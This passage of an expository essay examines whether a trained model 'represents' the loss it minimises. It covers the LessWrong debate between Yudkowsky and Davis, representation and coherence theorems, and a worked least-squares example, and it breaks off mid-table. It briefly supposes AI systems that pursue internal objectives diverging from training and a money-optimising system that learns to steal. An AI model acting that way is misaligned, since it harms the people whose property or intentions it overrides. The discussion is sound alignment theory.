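# Representation theorems and trained models: does optimal behaviour count as representing a utility function?

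## The question: does a fitted line represent the error it minimises?

Least squares is the standard method for fitting a straight line to a set of points. A statistician squares the vertical distances between the points and each candidate line, averages them, and keeps the line with the lowest average. The result is two numbers, a slope and an intercept. Does that line represent the squared error it minimises?

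One answer is no, because the line is only a rule for turning one quantity into another, and neither its slope nor its intercept encodes a distance, a square or an average. The other answer is yes, in the sense that matters to decision theory, because no other line has a lower squared error, so someone who cared only about squared error would have picked this one. People who give the second answer appeal to representation theorems, which prove that any preferences meeting stated conditions can be described as maximising some utility function, or its expected value.

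Both answers appeared in March 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in the risks of artificial intelligence. The writers cared far more about neural networks than about lines. Engineers train a network by reducing a measure of error, and people who want to predict how the network will behave in new situations want to know whether that measure has become something like a goal inside it. A fitted line is a good test case because every part of it can be inspected.

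### Preferences, utilities, losses and policies

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred options get higher numbers. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, one utility function for that person is 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. Another is 100, 7 and 0, because the order is the same. The sizes of the gaps start to matter when the options are uncertain. Suppose the person can choose between coffee for certain and a coin toss that yields tea or water. On the first set of numbers, the toss has an expected value of 2, the same as coffee. On the second, it has an expected value of 50, while coffee has 7. A person who prefers the toss therefore fits the second set and not the first. An observer can work this out from the choices alone, even if the person has never thought of a number. If a utility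 function is attributed to a system only because the system's choices are optimal for it, it should be called a *behavioural* utility function.

A loss function is the measure of error that training reduces. Statlect's *Loss function*, an entry in an online statistics textbook, explains that we prefer estimates with small errors, and that a loss function makes this preference precise by assigning a number to each error. The preference here is the statistician's, and the dispute is over whether the fitted model also has anything like it.

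For a single example with input x and correct output y, the squared error of a function f is (y − f(x))². Over a dataset D of n examples, the mean squared error is

L(D, f) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

The lecture notes *Loss and Cost Functions* reserve "loss" for a single example and "cost" for the total over the dataset, but many writers use "loss" for both. More confusingly, "loss" can also mean either the formula above, which takes both a dataset and a function, or the function L_D(f) that results from fixing the dataset. L_D(f), the *data-fixed loss*, assigns each candidate function a single score. (Programmers call fixing one argument ahead of the others "currying", a term that also appears in the LessWrong discussion.) Squared error can rank lines only after the data are fixed, and it then ranks every possible line.

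A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy is to turn on the heating below a certain temperature. A prediction function is also a policy, since it takes in x and outputs a guess at y. The fitted line is therefore about the simplest policy anyone could write down.

A neural network is also a prediction function, but it has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, while the line has two. Algebra gives the line's best slope and intercept directly, but no such formula exists for a network, so engineers use gradient descent. They calculate how the loss on some examples would change if each parameter moved slightly, shift every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. If θ stands for all the parameters and η for the step size, each round replaces θ with θ − η∇L_D(θ), where ∇L_D(θ) lists how sensitive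 the loss is to each parameter.

All of this concerns the training distribution, the population of inputs used to test and adjust the model during training. How the finished model handles other inputs is a separate question, and theorists study it separately. Poggio Lab's *Approximation theory*, a set of MIT lecture slides, places minimising a loss on a training set under optimisation theory and generalisation under learning theory.

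### The exchange of 2022 to 2024

The argument began with a claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. The list comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In item 16, Yudkowsky wrote that training an AI on an exact loss function, however hard, does not thereby create an "explicit internal representation" of that function which the AI then goes on to pursue in "distribution-shifted environments", meaning circumstances unlike those of training.

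Yudkowsky's evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. It produced humans, who do not set out to maximise that number and who, as he noted, invented contraception. He called this the only known case of its kind. He also gave a theoretical reason to expect the same result again. A search with limited resources stops at the first solutions that do well by the outer standard, and those solutions will not have the standard as their own aim. He was arguing against a family of proposals for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. These proposals assume that enough training on a loss built from some simple concept will yield a system devoted to that concept.

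Yudkowsky broadened the complaint in item 17 of the MIRI list. Developers can run a loss function over a system's observable behaviour, but he saw no general method for putting a particular property inside the system or checking that it is there.

Zack M. Davis, a programmer who had been reading machine-learning textbooks, answered Yudkowsky in *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (2024). As the title suggests, he described deep learning as curve fitting, and he avoided words like "neural network" and "training" because they suggest taming an animal. He agreed with the literal content of item 16, that fitting a function by gradient descent creates no explicit internal representation of the loss function. But he thought nobody should have expected one, and he asked why anyone would want it and what it would even mean. If he fits a line to points by mean squared error, he argued, the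 line obviously contains no representation of squared-error minimisation in general.

In Davis's view, the loss function is part of the fitting process, where it determines how the choice of line responds to the data. Mean squared error is more sensitive to outliers than mean absolute error, so a stray point will pull the line further when squared error is used. He also thinks it makes no sense to talk about what a loss function implies apart from any data ("Mean squared error of what?"). He traces the confusion to a picture in which training produces an inner agent. If agents have utility functions, gradient descent starts to look like a botched attempt to copy the loss function into the agent's utility function.

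Davis did not claim that inner agents are impossible, but he thought it more likely that people would build agents on purpose, with fitted functions as components. He did not regard such systems as safe. He imagined one that kept improving its estimate of how much money each action would add to a bank account. If theft raised the balance, the system would learn to steal. The problem would come from the choice of function to approximate and would not require a hidden agent whose aims had diverged from the loss.

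One commenter under Davis's post thought that the two men were merely using "loss function" differently, Yudkowsky for the loss with the training data fixed and Davis for the formula alone. In Yudkowsky's sense, a network that modelled its loss function would also have to model the process that generated the training data. The commenter saw a reason to want this: the loss would then include many examples of outcomes that people rated good or bad, and a model that had absorbed them would know the difference for the task at hand, whereas the formula for squared error contains no such information. A second commenter also said that "loss" in alignment discussions means the loss on a particular task. Yudkowsky's own example of inclusive genetic fitness favours this reading, since an organism has a fitness only in some environment.

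The distinction clears up part of the dispute, but it doesn't settle whether a fitted line represents the error it minimises. The slope and intercept don't store the data points they came from or the operation of squaring, so it is unclear how they could represent even the data-fixed loss.

A longer comment in the same thread supplied a sense by proposing to treat the loss function and the data together as an environment with an element of chance, because examples are sampled randomly. Gradient descent then selects a policy with a low average loss in this environment. If the selected policy has the lowest possible loss, it is optimal, and the data-fixed loss serves as the utility function for which it is optimal, with the sign reversed because utility is maximised and loss is minimised.

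The commenter argued that, on this view, both men were wrong. Davis should not have found the question senseless, because decision theorists usually understand utility functions in terms of behaviour. A linear regression might contain nothing that denotes squared error and still be optimal with respect to it, which is enough for the representation theorems to apply. The commenter also argued that perfect training would guarantee a representation of the loss, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim that training does not guarantee one. At most, Yudkowsky could say that the theorems no longer apply when the loss is very low but not minimal.

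The commenter then conceded much of Yudkowsky's point. Item 16 refers to "explicit internal representation", which is not the notion of representation in the theorems. Yudkowsky was worried about inner optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for outputs that score well by some standard of its own. For hard problems unlike any in the training data, it is reasonable to expect elaborate computation inside the network, perhaps including search, and the commenter knew of no way to exclude this without crippling the network's ability to generalise. The claim in item 16 could therefore survive in a refined form, which is that even when a network has the minimum loss on its training data, there is no particular guarantee that any search it performs is a search for low loss.

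That refinement matters because people train networks to run them on new data. The comment's writer thought that a system that really had internalised its data-fixed loss would probably do nothing catastrophic, since it would not be planning for any world except the one in its training data. But it would not be especially likely to do what people wanted either, because they want it to extend sensibly to cases outside that data.

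The same commenter grouped Davis with Alex Turner, whose *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a related complaint about reward, the number that a reinforcement-learning environment returns after an action. The commenter thought both were making a "type error" objection, that the quantity used in training is the wrong kind of thing to be a trained system's goal, and considered this objection overstated.

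### Two senses of "represent"

The word "represent" has two meanings in this exchange. In decision theory, a utility function represents a set of choices when the choices are optimal according to that function. This is a relation between a function and some behaviour, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. For example, a soap film stretched across a wire frame settles into a shape whose area no small change could reduce. A physicist can describe the film as minimising area without supposing that it contains a formula for area.

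In the other sense, a system represents an objective if it has an explicit internal representation of it, which is a state or structure inside the system that encodes the objective and that the system uses to produce its outputs. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Davis discusses in the same post, has a component close to this. One of its networks estimates how a game will end, from +1 for a certain win for one player to −1 for a certain loss, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look for moves. An engineer can locate this network and change how AlphaGo plays by altering it.

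The definition above requires the system to use the encoding, so stored knowledge alone would not count. Another commenter objected to Davis that "the line is just a line" proves little about richer objects, because a large language model can write programs for many varieties of error minimisation, and something inside it must correspond to them. That may well be so, but a model can hold information about squared error, as it holds information about the French Revolution, without squared error being what steers its answers.

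Neither sense implies the other. The fitted line minimises squared error but encodes nothing about it. A weak chess program may have its objective written in its code, as an explicit rule for scoring positions, but search so shallowly for high-scoring moves that it regularly misses the best one.

Yudkowsky's denial and Davis's agreement concern encoding, while the longer comment's case against them begins from description. To that extent all three could be right, because the line could represent squared error in the descriptive sense but not in the encoding sense. It is still unclear whether anyone has shown that the descriptive sense applies to trained models, and how much we can infer from it if it does.

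### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the route from training to representation runs as follows.

1. With the data fixed, the loss function gives every candidate function a single score, and so ranks whole functions as a utility function would. The utility of a function f is −L_D(f).
2. Training finds the function with the lowest data-fixed loss on the menu. (A menu is the set of options from which a choice is made; here it holds every function that some setting of the parameters can produce.)
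3. The trained function is therefore optimal for the utility function in step 1.
4. Being optimal for a utility function is enough to represent it.

It follows that a trained model represents its training objective. The options in step 1 are entire functions, so fitting a line means choosing one line from all possible lines, and that choice determines the individual predictions. Step 2 assumes perfect training, an assumption stated openly in the longer comment. In step 4, "represent" has its decision-theoretic sense.

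The exchange also turns on a further step, which the first four do not contain:

5. The system will pursue the same objective on new inputs.

Yudkowsky denies that training ensures this, and the alignment proposals he attacks depend on it. The commenter who defended steps 1 to 4 did not claim it either. On the commenter's account, perfect training would make a network minimise loss perfectly on the training distribution. Training puts no pressure on behaviour outside that distribution, so there one has to rely on how the network happens to generalise.

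## What representation theorems assume and prove

The fourth step of that argument depends on the representation theorems, which differ in the kinds of options they cover and in how precisely they determine the utilities.

### Ranking a finite set of options

The simplest theorem needs only a finite set of options and a relation "at least as good as", written ≽, that meets two conditions. The relation is complete if, for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. (If both hold, the chooser is indifferent. If only x ≽ y holds, the chooser strictly prefers x.) It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. For any such relation there is a utility function u with

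u(x) ≥ u(y) if and only if x ≽ y.

The proof defines u(x) as the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, tea scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) is at least u(y). If the preference is strict, u(x) also counts x, which u(y) leaves out, so u(x) is higher.

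Completeness and transitivity are also necessary, because the real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent those preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

Economists call such a utility function ordinal because only the order of its numbers matters. Infinite sets of options can require a further condition. For example, a buyer might always prefer the larger of two houses, and the cheaper one if they are the same size. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if size and price vary continuously, no utility function fits it. Each size would need its own stretch of the number line, from the most expensive house of that size to the cheapest, and the line cannot hold that many separate stretches. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a continuity condition, which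 this buyer's ranking violates, guarantees a utility function for the sets of options that economists usually study.

### Inferring the ranking from choices

An observer can see which item a person takes from a menu, but not how the person ranks the items. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed what is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, a test of whether such choices are consistent. For a person who takes exactly one item from each menu, the axiom requires that if they take x when y is available, they never take y when x is available.

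Two menus are enough to violate it. Offered tea and coffee, a customer takes tea. Offered tea, coffee and water, the same customer takes coffee. If each choice is the single best item on its menu, then u(tea) > u(coffee) on the evidence of the shorter menu and u(coffee) > u(tea) on the evidence of the longer one. No utility function rationalises both. (The words "single best" matter. If ties are allowed, a function that gives every drink the same number rationalises any choices whatever.)

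If the observed menus include every pair and every triple of options, choices that satisfy the weak axiom always come from some ranking. With fewer menus, choices can satisfy the axiom and still form a loop. Suppose a person takes A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. No two of these choices conflict, because no two menus share more than one option. But any choice from a fourth menu containing all three options would violate the axiom, since the person has already turned down each option in favour of one of the others. For an arbitrary collection of menus, economists therefore use the strong axiom, which forbids loops of any length.

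Observed choices often don't determine even the order of the utilities. If someone takes tea from {tea, coffee, water} and the observer sees nothing else, then tea ranks first, but coffee and water could rank in either order. This one choice also can't violate the weak axiom, since a violation requires choices from two menus. This matters for trained models because a single training run selects one function from one menu.

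### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover the sizes of the gaps between utilities from choices between gambles, in a proof they added to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1947. The options in their theorem are lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. If L and M are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise. The theorem assumes that the chooser ranks all the lotteries over some set of outcomes and that the ranking obeys four axioms.

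- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p greater than 0.

Continuity excludes a person who would like an extra pound but would refuse any gamble for it that carried a risk of death, however small. Independence means that a part shared by two lotteries doesn't affect which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

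If the ranking satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M.

Take a person who prefers A to B and B to C. By continuity there is some lottery over A and C that is exactly as good as B, and suppose it turns out to be a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

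u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This number predicts choices the person has not yet made. Suppose they must choose between a gamble with a 50% chance of B and a 50% chance of C, and one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. By independence, replacing B with the 70/30 lottery makes the first gamble neither better nor worse, and the result is a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C. The second gamble is better because it gives a higher chance of A, and it also has the higher expected utility, 0.4 compared with 0.35. The general proof for a finite number of outcomes likewise converts every lottery into a chance of the best outcome and a chance of the worst, then ranks lotteries by the chance of the best.

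The choice of 1 and 0 for the endpoints was arbitrary. If we replace u with v = 10u + 3, then v(A) = 13, v(B) = 10 and v(C) = 3. The 70/30 lottery has an expected value of 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3 = 10, which still matches B, and the two gambles come to 6.5 and 7, in the same order as before. Any function au + b with a > 0 ranks lotteries in the same order as u, because its expected value is a times the expected value of u, plus b. This is called a positive affine transformation, and converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example.

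This is also the only freedom in assigning the utilities. Squaring them gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the three outcomes in order but puts B below a lottery that the person considers just as good. The choices therefore fix the ratio of the gaps, so the step from B up to A is three-sevenths of the step from C up to B on every allowed scale. The choices don't fix a zero, so it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another. They also don't fix a unit that would allow a comparison between two people.

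The axioms rule out some choices that people actually make. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known example. In the first choice, a person can have £1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person can have an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million, and otherwise gets nothing. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, this shared part should not matter, so no utility function fits this pair of choices.

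### Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as they are in roulette. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a set of states of the world, one of which is true, and a set of consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the chooser ranks all the acts. If the ranking meets Savage's seven axioms, there is a probability distribution P over states and a utility function u on consequences such that the chooser prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. According to *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025), the axioms in both models guarantee a utility function on consequences, and Savage's also guarantee a subjective belief about the states.

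A person's beliefs can be derived from their preferences alone. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning £100 if it rains tomorrow and winning £100 if a ball drawn from an urn of ten balls, three of them red, is red. If they also don't care which particular ball a prize depends on, their probability of rain is 0.3. One of Savage's axioms ensures that this probability does not depend on the size of the prize, and another provides events fine enough to measure any probability as precisely as one likes. A further axiom, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of independence: if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, those consequences cannot affect the choice between them.

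The distribution P is unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. However, the uniqueness of P depends on assuming that each consequence is equally valuable in every state. Suppose a person assigns probability 1/2 each to rain and dry weather. An observer could instead attribute to the person a probability of 1/4 for rain and 3/4 for dry weather, if they also doubled every utility in rain and multiplied every utility in dry weather by 2/3. The product of probability and utility stays the same in each state, so the person's choices fit both descriptions equally well.

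In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, drawing on a proof by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, dropped the division into acts, states and consequences. In their theorem, the chooser ranks propositions by how welcome the news would be that they are true. The main axiom is that if two propositions A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" ranks no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse. With the other axioms, this yields a probability and a utility for each proposition, and the utility of "A or B" is the average of the utilities of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. The result is less unique than Savage's, because several probability functions fit the same ranking, each with its own matching utilities, unless the utilities are unbounded both above and below.

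### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald took the loss function as given and derived the probabilities. Suppose tomorrow will be either dry or wet, and each way of leaving the house has a known loss in each kind of weather.

| Rule | Loss if dry | Loss if wet |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 1 | 4 |
| Good umbrella | 3 | 2 |
| Broken umbrella | 3 | 5 |

One rule dominates another if its loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Going without an umbrella dominates carrying the broken one because its loss is lower in both states (1 rather than 3, and 4 rather than 5). The good umbrella also dominates the broken one, with the same loss in dry weather and a lower loss in wet. Neither of the two remaining rules dominates the other. Statisticians call undominated rules admissible.

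Let π be the probability of dry weather. The expected loss is π + 4(1 − π) = 4 − 3π with no umbrella and 3π + 2(1 − π) = 2 + π with the good umbrella. These are equal at π = 1/2. Going without is best when π is higher, and the good umbrella is best when π is lower. The broken umbrella, with an expected loss of 5 − 2π, is not best for any π. Wald's theorem generalises this pattern. With finitely many states, observations and actions, a rule is admissible if and only if it minimises expected loss for some prior (a probability distribution over the states) that gives every state a positive probability. The probabilities must all be positive because someone certain of dry weather would be indifferent between losses of (1, 4) and (1, 5), although the first pair dominates the second.

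The theorem also needs randomised rules. If we add a flimsy umbrella, with a loss of 2.5 in dry weather and 3.5 in wet, neither of the surviving rules dominates it, but it is not best for any prior. A coin toss between the good umbrella and none does dominate it, with average losses of 2 and 3. *Complete Class*, a LessWrong essay on the foundations of decision theory, makes the same point with an example in which a mixture of two riskier actions beats a safe one in every state.

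The essay's proof is geometrical. It represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are the rule's losses in dry and wet weather. Since randomising can produce any point between two others, the achievable points form a solid shape with no dents. If a rule is admissible, no achievable point lies below and to the left of it, so a straight line through its point can separate the shape from that empty region. The slope of this line gives the prior. The line through (1, 4) and (3, 2) weights the two states equally, which matches the crossover at π = 1/2. With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

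Many priors can fit the same behaviour. A person who leaves the umbrella at home could have any π from 1/2 upwards. If the losses in wet weather were three times as large, the crossover would be at π = 3/4, so leaving the umbrella would be evidence of a different belief. The prior doesn't have to be a belief, though. *Complete Class* points out that the proof also works if the states are people and the losses are what each of them suffers from a joint decision. The weights then measure how much each person counts in the decision, and the result closely resembles a theorem by John Harsanyi that economists use to defend utilitarianism.

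Of all these theorems, Wald's is the closest in form to machine learning, where engineers choose a loss before training begins. But the theorem assumes a loss, so it cannot show that a trained system has one of its own. *Complete Class* sketches a version that instead assumes preferences, in the form of a ranking of actions in each state, and converts each ranking into numbers by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

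### Hypothetical choices and hidden mechanisms

The theorems about preferences assume a ranking of every option in their domain. Even with two outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, and no agent faces more than a small fraction of the possible choices between them. In Savage's theorem, an act can assign any consequence to any state, so the agent must even rank an act that delivers a dry walk home in every state, including those in which it pours. An analyst can hypothesize what the agent would choose in cases it never faces, but the theorem provides no way to check that hypothesis.

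From these assumptions, the theorems prove only that a utility function exists, which gives no more information about mechanism than the physicist's description of the soap film does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking expectations is legitimate. Some philosophers doubt that such results reveal anything about a mind.

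The word "representation" has the same modest meaning elsewhere in mathematics. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short explainer, compares the preference theorems to representing rotations of the plane with two-by-two matrices, where multiplying the matrices corresponds to performing one rotation after another. It also notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is surprising because one number per outcome can encode preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

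That compression is possible only because the axioms tie so many choices together, and the argument about trained models lacks it. The theorems start from a full ranking and derive a function. The LessWrong commenter who defended steps 1 to 4 held that optimality for squared error is enough for them to apply, but if we already know that a choice is optimal for some stated function, the function describes the choice by definition and no theorem is needed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would add uniqueness, meaning that no essentially different utility function fits equally well. But it requires a ranking of every lottery, which a single optimal choice does not supply.

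### Do agents without a utility function lose out?

Writers on AI safety have often predicted that highly capable systems will maximise expected utility, on the grounds that anything else would be wasteful. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out the usual reasoning in two steps. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof that anyone who does not maximise expected utility violates one of their axioms. The second is the claim that anyone who violates the axioms is disposed to make sequences of choices that are sure to leave them worse off than they needed to be.

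Thought experiments called money pumps, not the theorem itself, support the claim that violating the axioms leads to certain loss. In one example, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with C. They will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, which leaves them with C again and three pence poorer.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked this use of the theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He defined a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent that no utility function represents is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite for this claim and found that none of them proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker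 and Jeffrey contain nothing about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that must lose money, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley mainly challenged the completeness assumption. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either one makes you prefer it. But suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. No single utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign the album the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar,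 while assigning the egg plus a dollar a higher utility than the egg.

Gaps can also expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent has A and may swap it for B, then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. Its preferences permit both swaps but don't require either, because it has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. If it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. Thornley proposed that such an agent follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it would refuse A−. He argued that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

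The policy makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends each of the four axioms with money pumps, holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley replied that, whether or not reason requires this, a prediction about advanced AI depends on such systems actually ignoring their past options. He saw no reason to expect that they would, since remembering those options helps an agent avoid money pumps.

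A commenter on Thornley's post sketched a proof of the missing theorem. The penny cycle would establish transitivity, and wherever an agent had no preference, the commenter would swap its goods in whichever direction completed a cycle. Wald's theorem would supply the rest of the proof. Thornley replied that his policy blocks the swaps and that the penny cycle rules out only cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences.

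Another commenter then constructed a money pump for that agent, in which it takes C rather than A, then pays a penny to move up to B and another to reach A. Thornley replied that an agent that knew about the trades in advance would take A at the start. But he added that he had become less confident that artificial agents will have this knowledge, and that there may be some reason to expect their preferences to be transitive after all.

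Other critics thought Thornley's title misleading, since the theorems he lists have something to do with coherence. One of them proved a small theorem to make the point. Suppose an agent names a price, positive or negative, for every switch between two situations, and no one can extract money from it by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started. If the agent would pay to switch from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to switch from C back to A. But an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences, and the same critic accepted that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition.

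*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, is a more substantial reply. It treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less than either. John therefore vetoes any offer to replace mushroom with anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to replace anchovy with pepperoni. If they instead let these vetoes lapse at random, some mushroom pizzas will become anchovy and some anchovy pizzas will become pepperoni. They can choose the probabilities so that anchovy turns up exactly as often as before. They then get less mushroom and more pepperoni, which both of them want. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps is pursuing a dominated strategy and has an incentive to commit to complete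 preferences. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch, and it assumes, among other things, that the members agree on which offers are likely.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which is short-sightedly vetoing every trade that any subagent dislikes. He agreed that this rule leads to dominated strategies. For example, an agent that could swap A for B, and then B for an improved version of A, would veto the first swap and miss the improvement, while an agent that looked ahead would make both swaps.

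A more recent attempt, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, posted in April 2026, does not assume preferences. It starts with agents whose behaviour depends only on the list of lotteries in front of them. Almost any agent meets this condition, including one that always takes the first item on the list. The agent must also be stable, meaning that when it chooses a successor and some candidate would produce the same results as the agent itself, its choice must lead to those results. An agent that always takes the first item is not stable, because it would appoint the first candidate, whoever that was. According to the post's theorem, the agents that meet both conditions are exactly the expected utility maximisers. This is closer to what the AI safety argument needs, but it doesn't refute Thornley, because the theorem doesn't cover an agent following his policy.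 Such an agent treats a choice between B and A− differently depending on whether it once turned down A, so its behaviour depends on more than the lotteries in front of it.

Some of Thornley's commenters thought that gaps and memories were irrelevant, because decision theory concerns only what a system does. If an agent refuses A− because of something it gave up earlier, it behaves as if it had ranked everything. Thornley accepted that enough varied choices would eventually force such an agent to act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen. But he denied that behaviour alone could settle whether an agent is wasting its resources. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money if it ranks flavours, but if it ranks whole sequences of trades, it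 may be getting the sequence it likes best. An observer has to decide what the options are before using the agent's choices as evidence for either interpretation.

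## What a least-squares line reveals about its objective

When we fit a line to data, we know the options are all the lines y = ax + b, one for each pair of numbers a and b. We can calculate which one minimises a given loss. For example, the data might be the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5).

No straight line passes through all three. On a straight line, the height at x = 1 is halfway between the heights at x = 0 and x = 2. The middle point has a height of 1, but halfway between 0 and 5 is 2.5. Write r₀, r₁ and r₂ for a line's errors at the three points, where an error is the data value minus the line's prediction. For every line,

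r₀ − 2r₁ + r₂ = 0 − 2 × 1 + 5 = 3,

because the same combination of the line's own predictions is always zero. Any three errors that satisfy this equation belong to some line, so choosing a line amounts to deciding where to put an amount of error that has to go somewhere.

Squared error penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total, so minimizing it spreads the error across the points. The errors are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, which gives the line y = 2.5x − 0.5. Absolute error depends only on the total size of the errors. Since an error at the middle point counts double in the equation, minimizing absolute error puts all of the error there. The errors are then 0, −1.5 and 0, and the line is y = 2.5x.

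| Line | Errors | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2.5x − 0.5 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| y = 2.5x − 0.3 | 0.3, −1.2, 0.3 | 1.62 | 1.8 |
| y = 2.5x | 0, −1.5, 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

(These are totals. Dividing them by three gives averages and leaves the order of the lines unchanged.)

The argument from training to representation holds up to step 4 for the line in the top row. Algebra finds the exact minimum, so no other line has a lower squared error, and squared error represents the choice of this line in the descriptive sense. This description is informative because, as the bottom row shows, a different loss would have led to a different line.

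### A line that is almost the best

The line in the middle row is the least-squares line shifted up by 0.2. Its squared error is 1.62, which is 8% above the minimum. The two lines would be hard to tell apart on a graph, and either would do for most practical purposes. But step 2 of the argument, that training finds the lowest loss on the menu, is false of the shifted line, so step 3, that the trained function is optimal, does not follow. A utility function rationalises a choice only if nothing on the menu has a higher utility, and the unshifted line has a higher utility than the shifted one.

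The shifted line is exactly optimal for a different loss, in which the size of each error is raised to the power 1.5. Under this loss it scores 1.64, the least-squares line 1.71 and the least-absolute-error line 1.84. The loss is not contrived, as it lies between absolute error (power 1) and squared error (power 2). An observer who insists on exact optimality would therefore have to treat it as the shifted line's objective, even if the line came from someone who was minimising squared error and stopped slightly early.

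Gradient descent stops before it reaches the minimum. Suppose we start from the line y = 0 and apply the update rule to the mean squared error of these three points with a step size of 0.1. After 28 rounds the line is roughly y = 2.28x − 0.20, with a total squared error of about 1.617. After 100 rounds the total is within 0.0001 of the minimum. In exact arithmetic it never reaches the minimum, because each round removes only a fraction of the remaining gap. Engineers also stop training a network before it reaches the minimum, usually without knowing how far away it is.

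One could relax the requirement and say that a loss approximately represents a choice if the choice comes within some margin of the best. This is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion. A margin of 0.12 on the squared error admits slopes from about 2.26 to 2.74, and it would be odd to say we had shown that all these lines share one objective when many of them are closer to optimal for some other loss. The LessWrong commenter who defended the argument conceded that Yudkowsky could object at this point, and given this range of slopes, the concession seems larger than it looked. A very low loss narrows down what a model does on the training data, but it does not identify squared error as the objective for which the model is optimal.

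### The fitter and the finished line

In Davis's account, the person doing the fitting chooses the line, and that choice responds to the data. We can test for this response by changing the data and seeing whether the choice of line changes.

Leave the two outer points where they are and move the middle one up or down. If its height is m, the procedures choose these lines:

| Loss the procedure minimises | Line chosen | Rise in the line when m rises by 1 |
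|---|---|---|
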